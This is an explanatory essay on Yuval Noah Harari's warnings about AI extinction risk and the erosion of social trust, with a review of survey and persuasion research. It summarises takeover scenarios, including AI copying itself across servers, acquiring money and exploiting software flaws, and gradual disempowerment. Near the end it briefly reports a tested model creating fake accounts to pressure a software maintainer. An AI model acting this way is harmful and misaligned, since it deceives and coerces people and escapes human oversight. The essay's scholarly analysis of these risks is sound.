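# Yuval Noah Harari on AI extinction risk and the collapse of social trust

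## What did Harari say in 2023 and 2024 about which AI danger comes first?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a research fellow at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He wrote *Sapiens*, a popular history of humankind, and *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks up to AI. Since early 2023 he has been among the most prominent people outside computer science to warn about AI. He says AI may soon destroy the trust that democracy depends on. He has also signed warnings that humanity could lose control of its civilisation or die out.

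Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, even if people survive. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems that shape their lives. Social trust is people's readiness to rely on strangers and on shared institutions such as courts, money, elections and the press. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. An agent is a system that makes decisions and acts on them, unlike a tool, which a person directs. Much of Harari's alarm comes from his view that AI has changed from a tool into an agent.

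### The statements in order

On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the New York Times ran a guest essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that wants technology to serve people's interests. The essay opens by asking whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it told you there was a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone aboard. The three wrote that half the AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something about as bad.

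The rest of the essay is about language and hardly mentions extinction. The three argued that law, money, religion and nations all come out of language, so a machine that masters it holds the "master key to civilization". Democracy is a conversation, they said, so it becomes untenable once language is hacked. They contrasted this with *The Terminator*, in which robots shoot people in the streets. AI would not need to shoot anyone, they argued, and if it did want people shot, it could get humans to pull the trigger by telling them the right story. The survey figure on extinction gets the reader's attention, but the three never connected it to their argument about democracy, which concerns a different danger.

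Harari made the same shift in focus on his own a month later, in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, an essay he wrote for The Economist in April 2023. He wrote that older fears were about machines using physical means to kill, enslave or replace people, whereas the new tools threaten "the survival of human civilisation from an unexpected direction", through words, sounds and images. He leaves open what would happen to the people in that civilisation.

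In early July he spoke in Geneva at AI for Good, a summit organised by the United Nations' telecommunications agency. *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust*, a Fortune newsletter by Vanham and Gordon (2023), reports that he warned about fake humans, his term for AI systems that pass as people in conversation or online. In the line that people quote most, he said that if nobody can tell them from real humans, "trust will collapse, and with it, at least free society". He added that dictatorships might manage somehow, but democracies would not. It was Vanham and Gordon who called this AI's "most imminent threat to society" and wrote that he chose it "rather than warning broadly about 'the risk of extinction'". They may well have summarised the talk accurately, but they quote nothing in which Harari compares the two dangers, so the newsletter does not establish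 that he ranked them himself.

Two months later, Fortune put more emphasis on extinction. Reporting on Harari's talk at the CogX festival in London on 12 September, Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, wrote that he saw AI as a species that "could trigger humanity's extinction". The word "extinction" is Taylor's. Harari spoke of "the end of human history", which he immediately explained as the end of the period in which human beings dominate. Humans could outlive that period. Taylor exaggerated, but the account had some basis in the talk. Harari described the disasters that followed the Industrial Revolution, including imperialism, communism and Nazism, and said it had taken a century or more of failed experiments to get industrial society roughly right. He then said, "Maybe we don't survive it this time." Even if "we" do, he continued, the process could destroy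 hundreds of millions of lives.

By March 2024 Harari was again warning about trust. In a conversation with the political scientist Ian Bremmer in New York, summarised in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), he said that AI could "destroy trust between people and destroy the ability to have a conversation", and he called this a "social weapon of mass destruction". In the same conversation he made a larger claim than the one about democracy, calling AI the first technology in history that can take power away from humans.

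In autumn 2024, while promoting *Nexus*, Harari told Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, that "the big robot rebellion is nowhere in sight". By robot rebellion he means the film scenario in which machines rise against their makers and seize power by force. Gardels's *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator* also records Harari's complaint that this image misleads people, who look around, see no Terminators, and conclude that all is well. In October he put it more carefully in the Financial Times, writing in *Beware the AI bureaucrats* (2024) that a rebellion is "extremely unlikely to happen any time soon" because "the technology is just not there". He called present AIs idiot savants, good at chess, folding proteins or composing texts, but without the general intelligence needed to build a robot army and take over a country. He warned instead about AI bureaucrats, systems inside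 existing institutions that decide on loans, jobs, prison sentences or bombing targets.

### The warnings he signed, and one he did not

Harari speaks vividly and loosely in interviews, so it helps to look at the texts he endorsed in writing. The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It is dated 22 March 2023, two days before the New York Times essay. A press release that the Australian news agency AAP carried on 29 March listed Harari first among the main co-signatories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. It asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs,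 whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The letter includes both Harari's worry about trust and the worry about replacement, and does not put either first.

When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute asked prominent signatories for comments and published them in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Harari's comment, published nine days after the London talk, is in his own words rather than a reporter's. He asked readers to suppose that a fleet of highly intelligent aliens were a few years from Earth. They might cure cancer, but they "might also enslave or even exterminate us". He wrote that AI is such an alien intelligence, except that it comes from our own laboratories, and that without action "within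 a few years we might lose control of our planet and our future". He mentions extermination as part of the analogy, while his direct warning about AI is that we might lose control. But he probably wouldn't have chosen that analogy if he thought AI posed no deadly threat.

The best-known warning of the period is a single sentence that puts "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced it on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Harari is not on the list of signatories in the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, although Harris and Raskin are. Any account that says he signed is probably confusing the statement with the pause letter. He does not seem to have explained his absence, which is weak evidence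 of disagreement given what he put his name to next.

Harari co-authored a scientific paper on managing AI risks, an earlier version of which came out in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in Science on 20 May 2024, timed for an international AI safety summit that week (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, 2024). The first two listed authors, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are two of the founders of modern machine learning. At least fifteen of Harari's 24 co-authors had signed the extinction statement.

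Bengio and colleagues address both of Harari's concerns together. They write that advanced AI threatens to "weaken our shared understanding of reality that is foundational to society", in a passage that also covers inequality, surveillance and mass manipulation. Training may also give autonomous systems goals that nobody intended, because the reward signal only roughly captures what developers want and the training data never cover every situation. A capable system with the wrong goals could gain people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit flaws in the software that banks and armies use. It might not need to do any of this, since firms and governments under competitive pressure may hand over decisions to it. Unchecked, all this could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They write that whether to worry about present harms or future ones "is not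 a question of either/or".

The 25-author text explicitly names human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. Harari might have worded this differently himself, but his co-authorship is good evidence that he was willing to stand behind it by May 2024.

### The survey behind the aeroplane

The only number in Harari's argument from these years is in the New York Times essay. It comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) replied.

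In the survey, AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways. It asked respondents to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. The median respondent gave 5 percent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", but 48 percent of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave it zero. AI Impacts also asked a subset of respondents one of two versions of a more direct question. The median answer was 5 percent among those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 10 percent among a different group asked how likely human *inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same thing.

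Harari and colleagues wrote that half of those surveyed saw a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". That is true of the question about failure to control AI, which only some of the 738 respondents saw, and nearly true of the broad question, which gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. On the version closest to the essay's phrasing, half gave 5 percent or more, so the essay doubled the figure. The 10 and 5 percent medians are also inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. AI Impacts suggested that the inconsistency was noise, since different people answered the two versions, or that it came from the well-known tendency to find a more detailed story more believable.

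A larger survey followed in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the group wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues and heard back from 2,778, or 15 percent. It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, and every version produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, which makes it less likely that frightened researchers were keener to reply. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. That figure therefore looks fairly solid as a measure of opinion, though whether the median rises to 10 percent depends on the question's wording.

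The day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called its aeroplane comparison "wildly misleading". He objected that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a lot of data, while the AI figures were made up. AI Impacts concedes much of this. It treats the answers as rough guesses and says they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. Giansiracusa seems right about the analogy, since an engineer who gives a one-in-ten chance of a crash can cite tests. But the essay didn't need the analogy, because the case for slowing down requires only that many of the people who build these systems think a catastrophe is possible and cannot rule it out.

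### Three losses, and whether he ranks them

Harari describes three different losses in his statements from these two years, and he moves between them without saying so. In Geneva and in most of the New York Times essay, the loss is democracy. In The Economist and in the phrase "the end of human history", it is a civilisation run by humans. In the aeroplane analogy, the comparison to exterminating aliens and the closing warning of the Science paper, it is human life. Some of these losses can happen without the others. A stable dictatorship has no democracy, but humans still run it. People who survive under AI systems they cannot switch off have lost control of their civilisation but not their lives, and this still counts as an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

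Harari is not on record as saying that the end of democracy would be worse than the end of humanity. His Geneva wording points the other way, because he says the loss of trust takes down "*at least* free society", which makes the end of democracy the minimum damage. He also does not say which of the three losses is most likely. He gives no figures of his own for any of them, though he states some forecasts much more firmly than others.

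Harari's timelines are the best evidence for which danger he puts first, but they order the dangers less clearly than his reputation suggests. The New York Times essay says AI might be running the American presidential race by 2028. In London he said it was very likely that AI would "eat up" human culture "in the next few years", and he gave humans "five, 10, 30" more years in the driver's seat. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, he said humans might lose control over the planet "within a few years". These periods overlap almost completely, and the only danger he clearly places later is the robot rebellion.

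Harari seems to order the dangers by how capable AI must be to cause each one. He thinks social media algorithms, which he calls primitive, were enough to damage democracy. Chatbots that can hold a conversation are enough to produce fake humans. A robot army would require general intelligence, which in October 2024 he thought no AI had. If AI improves step by step, the dangers that require less capable AI come earlier, and the collapse of trust comes first because AI that can cause it already exists. Harari does not lay out this reasoning himself, but it fits his examples better than a ranking by likelihood or severity.

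It also shows how little the "extremely unlikely" verdict covers. Harari considered only one route to catastrophe, a robot rebellion, and thought it unlikely in the near future because of what AI could not yet do. He was not estimating the risk of extinction, and his verdict is consistent with the Science paper, in which humans can lose control without any uprising. The verdict was also bound to become outdated because it depended on the state of the technology in 2024, and by 2026 Harari was warning chiefly about a race to superintelligence. He bears some of the blame if people misread him, however, because people who have only ever pictured extinction as the Terminator will reasonably dismiss extinction when they hear that the Terminator is a distraction.

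### His remedies

Harari was slow to propose specific rules for AI. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, noted that the New York Times essay contained no specific ideas for regulation or legislation, only an appeal to buy time. The pause letter of that same month did contain a demand. In Geneva, according to Vanham and Gordon, Harari went further and proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who create bots and let them run wild, along with a legal minimum that AI developers would have to invest in safety. Taylor lists three proposals he made in London: that bots have no right to free speech, that AI not be allowed to pass itself off as human, and that large investments in AI be taxed to pay for regulation and for institutions that can keep the technology under control. Bengio and colleagues later called on large technology companies and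 public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if necessary.

The ban on AI posing as human, backed by prison terms, addresses the fear about trust. It would do nothing about a system that openly identifies itself as AI and nobody can switch off. Compulsory safety spending, the tax and the pause make most sense for someone who also takes that second problem seriously, and Harari was asking for them in the same months he was telling audiences about fake humans.

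Harari was less clear about whether to limit the development of AI or only its deployment. "We can't just stop the development of technology," he said in London, and he urged his audience to separate the two, because a company that has built something does not have to release it. Yet six months earlier he had signed a letter asking laboratories to stop developing AI in one respect, by no longer training their largest models. The letter did not ask for a halt to AI work in general, so the two positions do not flatly contradict each other, but they call for different rules. A limit on deployment would keep fake humans away from the public but leave a laboratory free to continue building a system that it might not be able to control.

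## How is the loss of trust supposed to lead to catastrophe?

Harari has never set out the whole argument in one place, and he stresses different steps in different essays and interviews. His explanation of why large societies need trust and why AI endangers it hardly varies. He says much less about how a society without trust ends in catastrophe, and he seems to have at least three scenarios in mind.

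### Why strangers cooperate

The argument begins with cooperation. In his introduction to Klein and Harari (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*, the journalist Ezra Klein calls it the one major topic of Harari's books. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, his 2024 interview with Gardels, Harari gives the example of the atom bomb, which even the most brilliant physicist cannot build alone. She needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to build the reactor and farmers to feed everybody, millions of people who will mostly never meet. They work together because they accept the same story, such as a religion, a nation or an ideology. Money works in a similar way. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, published in Russian translation by ИноСМИ as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), Harari describes a stranger at a market who trusts him enough to give him bread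 for a piece of gold that she can neither eat nor wear.

Democracy needs a lot of this trust. Harari points out that citizens give up 20 to 60 percent of their income so that strangers at the other end of the country can have schools, hospitals and sewers. They also hand over power after losing an election, because they think the winners are mistaken but not out to destroy them. Once they think the winners do want to destroy them, every election becomes a war of survival, and the losers have no reason to accept the result.

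People build this trust with language, which until recently only humans could produce. AI can now produce it too, and can also simulate intimacy. cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), a summary of the Economist interview, reports that Harari contrasts AI with Hitler and Stalin, who could make a whole country listen to a radio speech but could not befriend each listener. An AI can be the confidant or lover of millions of people at once, remember things about them that they have forgotten, and use the relationship to sell a product or a politician.

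This is why Harari worries more about fake humans than about fake news. If democracy is a conversation, as he has said since 2023, the people in it need to know who is speaking. When a hundred accounts object to a new law, it matters a great deal to a voter whether they belong to a hundred neighbours or to one program. A voter who can never find out may reasonably stop listening to all of them.

Harari's argument has a gap here, because he also says that the stories that hold societies together need not be true. He points out that nobody knows what Jesus looked like, so all of the billions of portraits are invented, yet the image has helped to unite people for nearly 2,000 years. If invented stories can create trust, a machine that invents stories could presumably create it too. Harari does say that stories divide as well as unite, and that "narrative warfare" can break a society apart. But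 then the outcome depends on how people use AI. A million chatbots telling different stories might destroy cooperation, while a single AI telling everybody the same story would threaten freedom but leave cooperation intact.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

One way the loss of trust could lead to catastrophe is by letting mistakes go uncorrected. Harari thinks of dictatorship and democracy as two ways of moving information. In a dictatorship, all information flows to one centre, which makes all the decisions. A democracy spreads decisions around and can catch its own mistakes through elections, courts and a free press. Harari says elections alone are not enough, because a government that controls the judges and the newspapers can hold a vote every four years and win with 90 percent.

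All these mechanisms depend on trust. A newspaper can expose a blunder, but this changes nothing if readers assume the story is fake, and a court cannot settle a dispute if half the country thinks the judges belong to the enemy. Distrust could therefore stop a society from correcting its mistakes even while all its institutions formally remain in place. Harari also considers whether AI will favour dictatorship. Soviet planners failed partly because no group of officials could process a whole country's information, and an AI perhaps could. But AI makes mistakes too, and he expects that such a "Leninist AI" would eventually make a terrible one, with nothing in place to correct it.

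This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how humanity would go extinct. Most societies in history were bad at correcting their mistakes, and some of those mistakes killed millions, yet humanity survived. Failing to correct mistakes matters most when one of them allows no second attempt. Harari needs a mistake of that kind, and the most likely candidate is building an AI that nobody can control.

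### Rivals who cannot agree to slow down

Distrust between governments or companies could lead to that mistake. In 2024 Harari described a world split into rival systems, as in the Cold War, and said this would make it very difficult to act together on existential threats such as climate change and AI. Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) records him saying that humans have had thousands of years to learn to trust each other, and now buy food and medicine from strangers on the other side of the globe, but have no such experience with AI. He asked how people could restore trust among themselves before they develop superintelligent AI.

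*AI 與人類信任危機* (robertyjlai, 2026), a Taiwanese blogger's summary of a Keio lecture, adds an anecdote in which Harari asks the leaders of American and Chinese AI companies why they don't slow down, given that they admit the danger. They answer that they would like to, but cannot trust their rivals to do the same. He then asks whether they trust the superintelligence they are building, and they say yes. The story is secondhand and perhaps a little too neat, but the puzzle is real. People with long experience of checking and bargaining with other humans are proposing to rely on something nobody has any experience with.

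Of Harari's three stories, this one leads most directly to extinction. It ends with a race to build systems that nobody can control, much as in the Science paper he co-wrote. But its connection to fake humans is weak. Washington and Beijing distrusted each other long before chatbots, and distrust between governments differs from distrust between voters. Rivals can also reach agreements without much trust, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms-control treaties that let each side inspect the other. AI might make democracies too divided to negotiate or keep such a treaty, but Harari doesn't spell out this link, which his argument needs.

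### Takeover from within

Harari's most detailed story is about AI bureaucrats, and it doesn't require superintelligence. In his October 2024 essay for the Financial Times, he uses Mesopotamia to explain how AI systems that could never raise a robot army might still gain power. Before writing, you owned a field if your neighbours agreed that you did. Once officials kept records on clay tablets, the owner was whoever was listed on the tablet, even if the neighbours had picked the field's fruit for years. Kings could now tax distant villages and pay armies with the money. The people who wrote, stored and moved the documents became powerful, though they knew little outside their trade.

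Harari compares AI to a corporate lawyer on the savannah. Any lion is stronger than the lawyer, but once a legal system governs the savannah, the lawyer becomes more powerful than all the lions in the world, because their survival then depends on documents they cannot read. Similarly, a present-day AI would achieve little in the wild but a great deal inside a bank, a court or an army, where the work consists of handling information.

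He thinks this has already happened once. Human editors used to choose what went on the front page, which made them powerful. Lenin and Mussolini both edited newspapers before they ruled countries. Social media companies gave the job to algorithms whose only goal was to keep users on the site longer. Through experiments on millions of people, the algorithms came to spread greed, hate and fear, because these hold attention. Harari stresses that nobody at Facebook or YouTube told them to. The case is a reasonable example of how a narrow system in the right position can do wide damage without hostile intent, though how much damage the algorithms did is disputed. It is a less convincing example of lost control, because the companies could have changed the algorithms' goal at any time and had commercial reasons not to.

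Warfare is a harder case, because a human may approve every decision without really making it. When Gardels asked about Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, Harari said his contacts gave him two accounts. Some said officers bombed what the system selected and barely checked it. Others said the system pointed out buildings that analysts had overlooked, and the analysts then reviewed the evidence thoroughly. Harari said he did not know which account to believe, and suspected that practice had varied over the war.

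Harari grants that people could stop a single malfunction, such as an unauthorised attempt to launch a missile. But he expects billions of AI bureaucrats in hospitals, schools and armies all over the world. Gardels quotes his comparison with the coal and oil companies of a century ago. If they had promised to pull the plug should pollution become dangerous, Harari says, nobody could have held them to it, because you cannot pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution. On this view, people couldn't shut the AIs down even if the AIs didn't resist, because people couldn't do without the services that the AIs run.

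The point about dependence is strong, but Harari treats shutdown as all or nothing. Governments never switched off the Industrial Revolution, but they did take lead out of petrol and close coal plants. A hospital could likewise replace one faulty system and leave the rest running. Such repairs work only if people notice the fault, agree on it and have time to act, so the argument again depends on self-correction.

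Harari argues that dictatorships are no safer than democracies, and in some ways are more vulnerable. He says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI that wanted control of a dictatorship would need to manipulate only one paranoid man. This differs from his view in Geneva in 2023, when he said that dictatorships might somehow manage after trust collapsed.

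### Trust that moves to AI

In 2023 Harari warned that trust would collapse. The IMF (2024), summarising a podcast with him, similarly described AI as a risk to trust, humankind's most valuable resource. By August 2026 Harari had changed his forecast about trust, though he still ranked it above oil, money and chips.

Discussing finance with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, Harari said that few people understand the bond market even now, and that AI would invent instruments no human could follow. In some future crash, advisers would tell a president that the AI recommends a certain measure and that nobody knows why. Minton Beddoes asked whether people would lose all faith in such a system, as in 2008 but worse. According to ИноСМИ, he replied that trust may well pass from humans to AI, so that people stop believing each other and believe only the machines. He said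 this was already happening, since people who think bankers are corrupt put their savings into cryptocurrencies, and people who despise journalists rely on an algorithm to choose their news. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises the forecast the same way, and *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* (林, 2026) reports that he repeated the point about journalists in London in October.

Harari's examples are weaker than the idea. Many people scroll through a feed while believing very little of what they see, so scrolling is not the same as trusting. In the Russian translation he also describes cryptocurrency as money made by AI, which is wrong by his own standard. He told Gardels that a system is not AI if you can anticipate its every action, and a currency such as Bitcoin follows fixed rules that people wrote. Its use shows that some people prefer rules in software to bankers, which is different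 from trusting a machine that makes its own decisions.

Still, the revision matters because a transfer of trust could be harder to notice than a collapse. In a collapse, markets would freeze and people would reject election results. A transfer could feel like an improvement, because the AI would often be more patient and better informed than the people it replaced. The revision also adds a motive that was missing from the bureaucrats argument. In the Financial Times essay, institutions adopt AI because it is efficient, while in the later version people also want it to make decisions because they no longer trust one another to do so. cnyes calls this a voluntary surrender.

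The transfer of trust also makes his proposed ban on AI posing as human less useful, since people may know they are talking to a machine and prefer it. His advice to the London audience to join communities of real people they can trust fits the new version of his argument better, but it seems unlikely to hold back a change on the scale he describes.

### Many small dangers

Harari's second argument that AI poses an existential threat doesn't depend on trust. In November 2023 he told the Guardian that AI presents a large number of dangerous scenarios, each fairly improbable, which together threaten the survival of human civilisation.

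Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 50 such dangers, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.995 to the 50th power, or about 78 percent. That leaves about a 22 percent chance that at least one causes a catastrophe, even though each scenario is far-fetched on its own.

The total depends heavily on whether the dangers are separate. If all 50 are versions of one underlying failure, so that either all of them happen or none does, the total is 0.5 percent. It reaches its maximum of 25 percent (50 times 0.5) only if no two can happen together.

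| How the 50 dangers are related | At least one happens | Three or more happen |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 25% | 0% |
| Independent | about 22% | about 0.2% |
| All happen together or not at all | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Harari lists no dangers and gives no probabilities, so nobody can say where in this range his claim falls. A long list of scenarios proves little by itself, because the same failure can easily appear on it several times under different descriptions.

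The claim is also ambiguous about whether each danger would be existential on its own, which the sum requires. If Harari means that each would be merely bad but several together would be fatal, the last column is the relevant one, and overlap makes matters worse. Loss of trust could connect the dangers in either case, since a society that cannot agree on facts is worse at preventing all of them. If it doubled each chance to 1 percent, the total for independent dangers would rise from 22 to about 39 percent. The trust argument may work best as a claim that distrust makes other catastrophes more likely, though Harari doesn't put it this way.

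### Two academic accounts of slow catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, where a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, where smaller disruptions combine. These disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems alone do not cause a catastrophe, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Efforts to restore order fail because, after years of manipulation, people no longer believe each other or their governments. Countries absorbed in their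 own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh specifies what trust does in a catastrophe, which Harari leaves vague. In her scenario, distrust stops people from recovering after a power outage that it didn't cause. She also says the harm would spread through particular links between the economy, politics and the military, which regulators could in principle watch for warning signs. She leaves open how much damage is too much, and says that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

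Kasirzadeh is less convincing on whether the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach every country, but the world recovered from it, so the example gives little reason to think a collapse would last.

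*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that governments and markets serve people largely because they depend on them. Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. In the United States, labour receives around 60 percent of national income and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has pushed them to provide schools and the vote. Even a destructive ideology needs living believers to spread it, which has limited the harm it can do. If AI does the work, the fighting and the persuading, all of these pressures weaken together. A state funded by taxes from AI companies, for example, would have little reason to listen to its citizens.

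Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human oversight loses to one that doesn't, and the winners can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps even rich, but no longer control anything. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction.

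This fills the largest gap in Harari's argument about AI bureaucrats. He concedes that AI bankers and judges might be fairer and more efficient than human ones, and says only that the results could be disastrous "if things go wrong". He never explains why they would go wrong everywhere at once. Kulveit and colleagues argue that no system has to malfunction, because institutions gradually stop serving human interests once they can manage without humans. But trust plays only a small part in their account. People could trust each other completely and still lose their jobs, and with them their bargaining power. Harari's emphasis on trust mainly helps explain why people wouldn't notice and organise to stop this, a question Kulveit and colleagues raise themselves. People who rely on AI companions and advisers would find it harder to do either.

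The two academic accounts are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts them in a single category, "gradual loss of control". It defines the category by a critical event that triggers catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh does, but illustrates it with AI displacing human workers, as Kulveit and colleagues do. The difference matters in practice because a society prepared for every sudden shock could still go through the slow loss of influence.

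In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so the societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight over it, and that the conflict might begin well before the most advanced systems arrived. This could slow the process or send it in a very different direction, including a violent one.

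This objection applies somewhat less to Harari. Elections, courts and newspapers are the kind of restraint that Jedlička finds missing, and Harari gives a reason to expect them to fail. He would still have to show that they would fail in nearly every country at about the same time, since a few societies that could still correct their mistakes might be enough to prevent a permanent loss of control.

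## Does the evidence show AI eroding trust and democracy?

Harari's warning about trust is right only if AI can pass as human, or at least persuade people, if this affects politics, and if people trust each other less as a result. In the version he has given since August 2026, people must also trust machines more. Researchers have tested claims about AI's abilities far more thoroughly than claims about its effects on society.

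### Can people tell AI from humans?

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology students and the rest from an online panel, to play 1,023 games in total. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a human and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The researchers told some of the models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played this character, judges picked it over the actual person 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 percent with the same instructions.

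Without the character, judges took GPT-4.5 for human 36 percent of the time. They took an older model, GPT-4o, for human 21 percent of the time, about the same as ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In early 2025, then, AI didn't come across as human by default unless somebody set it up to do so. Most judges relied on small talk, but the few who said something strange, or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often.

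These models are old by now, so the figures probably understate what current AI can do. It is also easier to pose as a stranger for five minutes than as a neighbour, whose account has years of history and mutual friends behind it. But the judges knew that one of the two was a machine, and people online usually get no such warning. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, where some editors published them. OpenAI detected the operation, which suggests that the companies running the models may be better placed to catch fake humans than the people who meet them.

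An AI may also create fake people while pursuing a task of its own. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model under test had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

The evidence supports this part of Harari's claim, at least for short text conversations with an AI told to pass as human.

### Can AI change political views?

Two large studies from December 2025 found that AI chatbots can change voters' views of candidates. In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with an AI that argued for one of the top two candidates in a national election. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political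 Persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a larger shift than a typical video advert produces, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained over a month later.

A 3.9-point shift in preference is much smaller than a shift of 3.9 percent of votes, because somebody who moves from 10 to 14 on that scale will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to real campaigns.

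In a far larger study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Kobi Hackenburg, almost 77,000 people each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The most persuasive chatbots gave the most information but also the most misinformation, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The misinformation probably arises because a system pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs short of true ones. David Rand, who worked on both studies, says that lies are no more compelling than the truth. In the Nature study, the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

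*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with expert debaters. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had weeks to prepare.

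| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of this had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but nobody has measured the effect of talking to the same AI every day for years.

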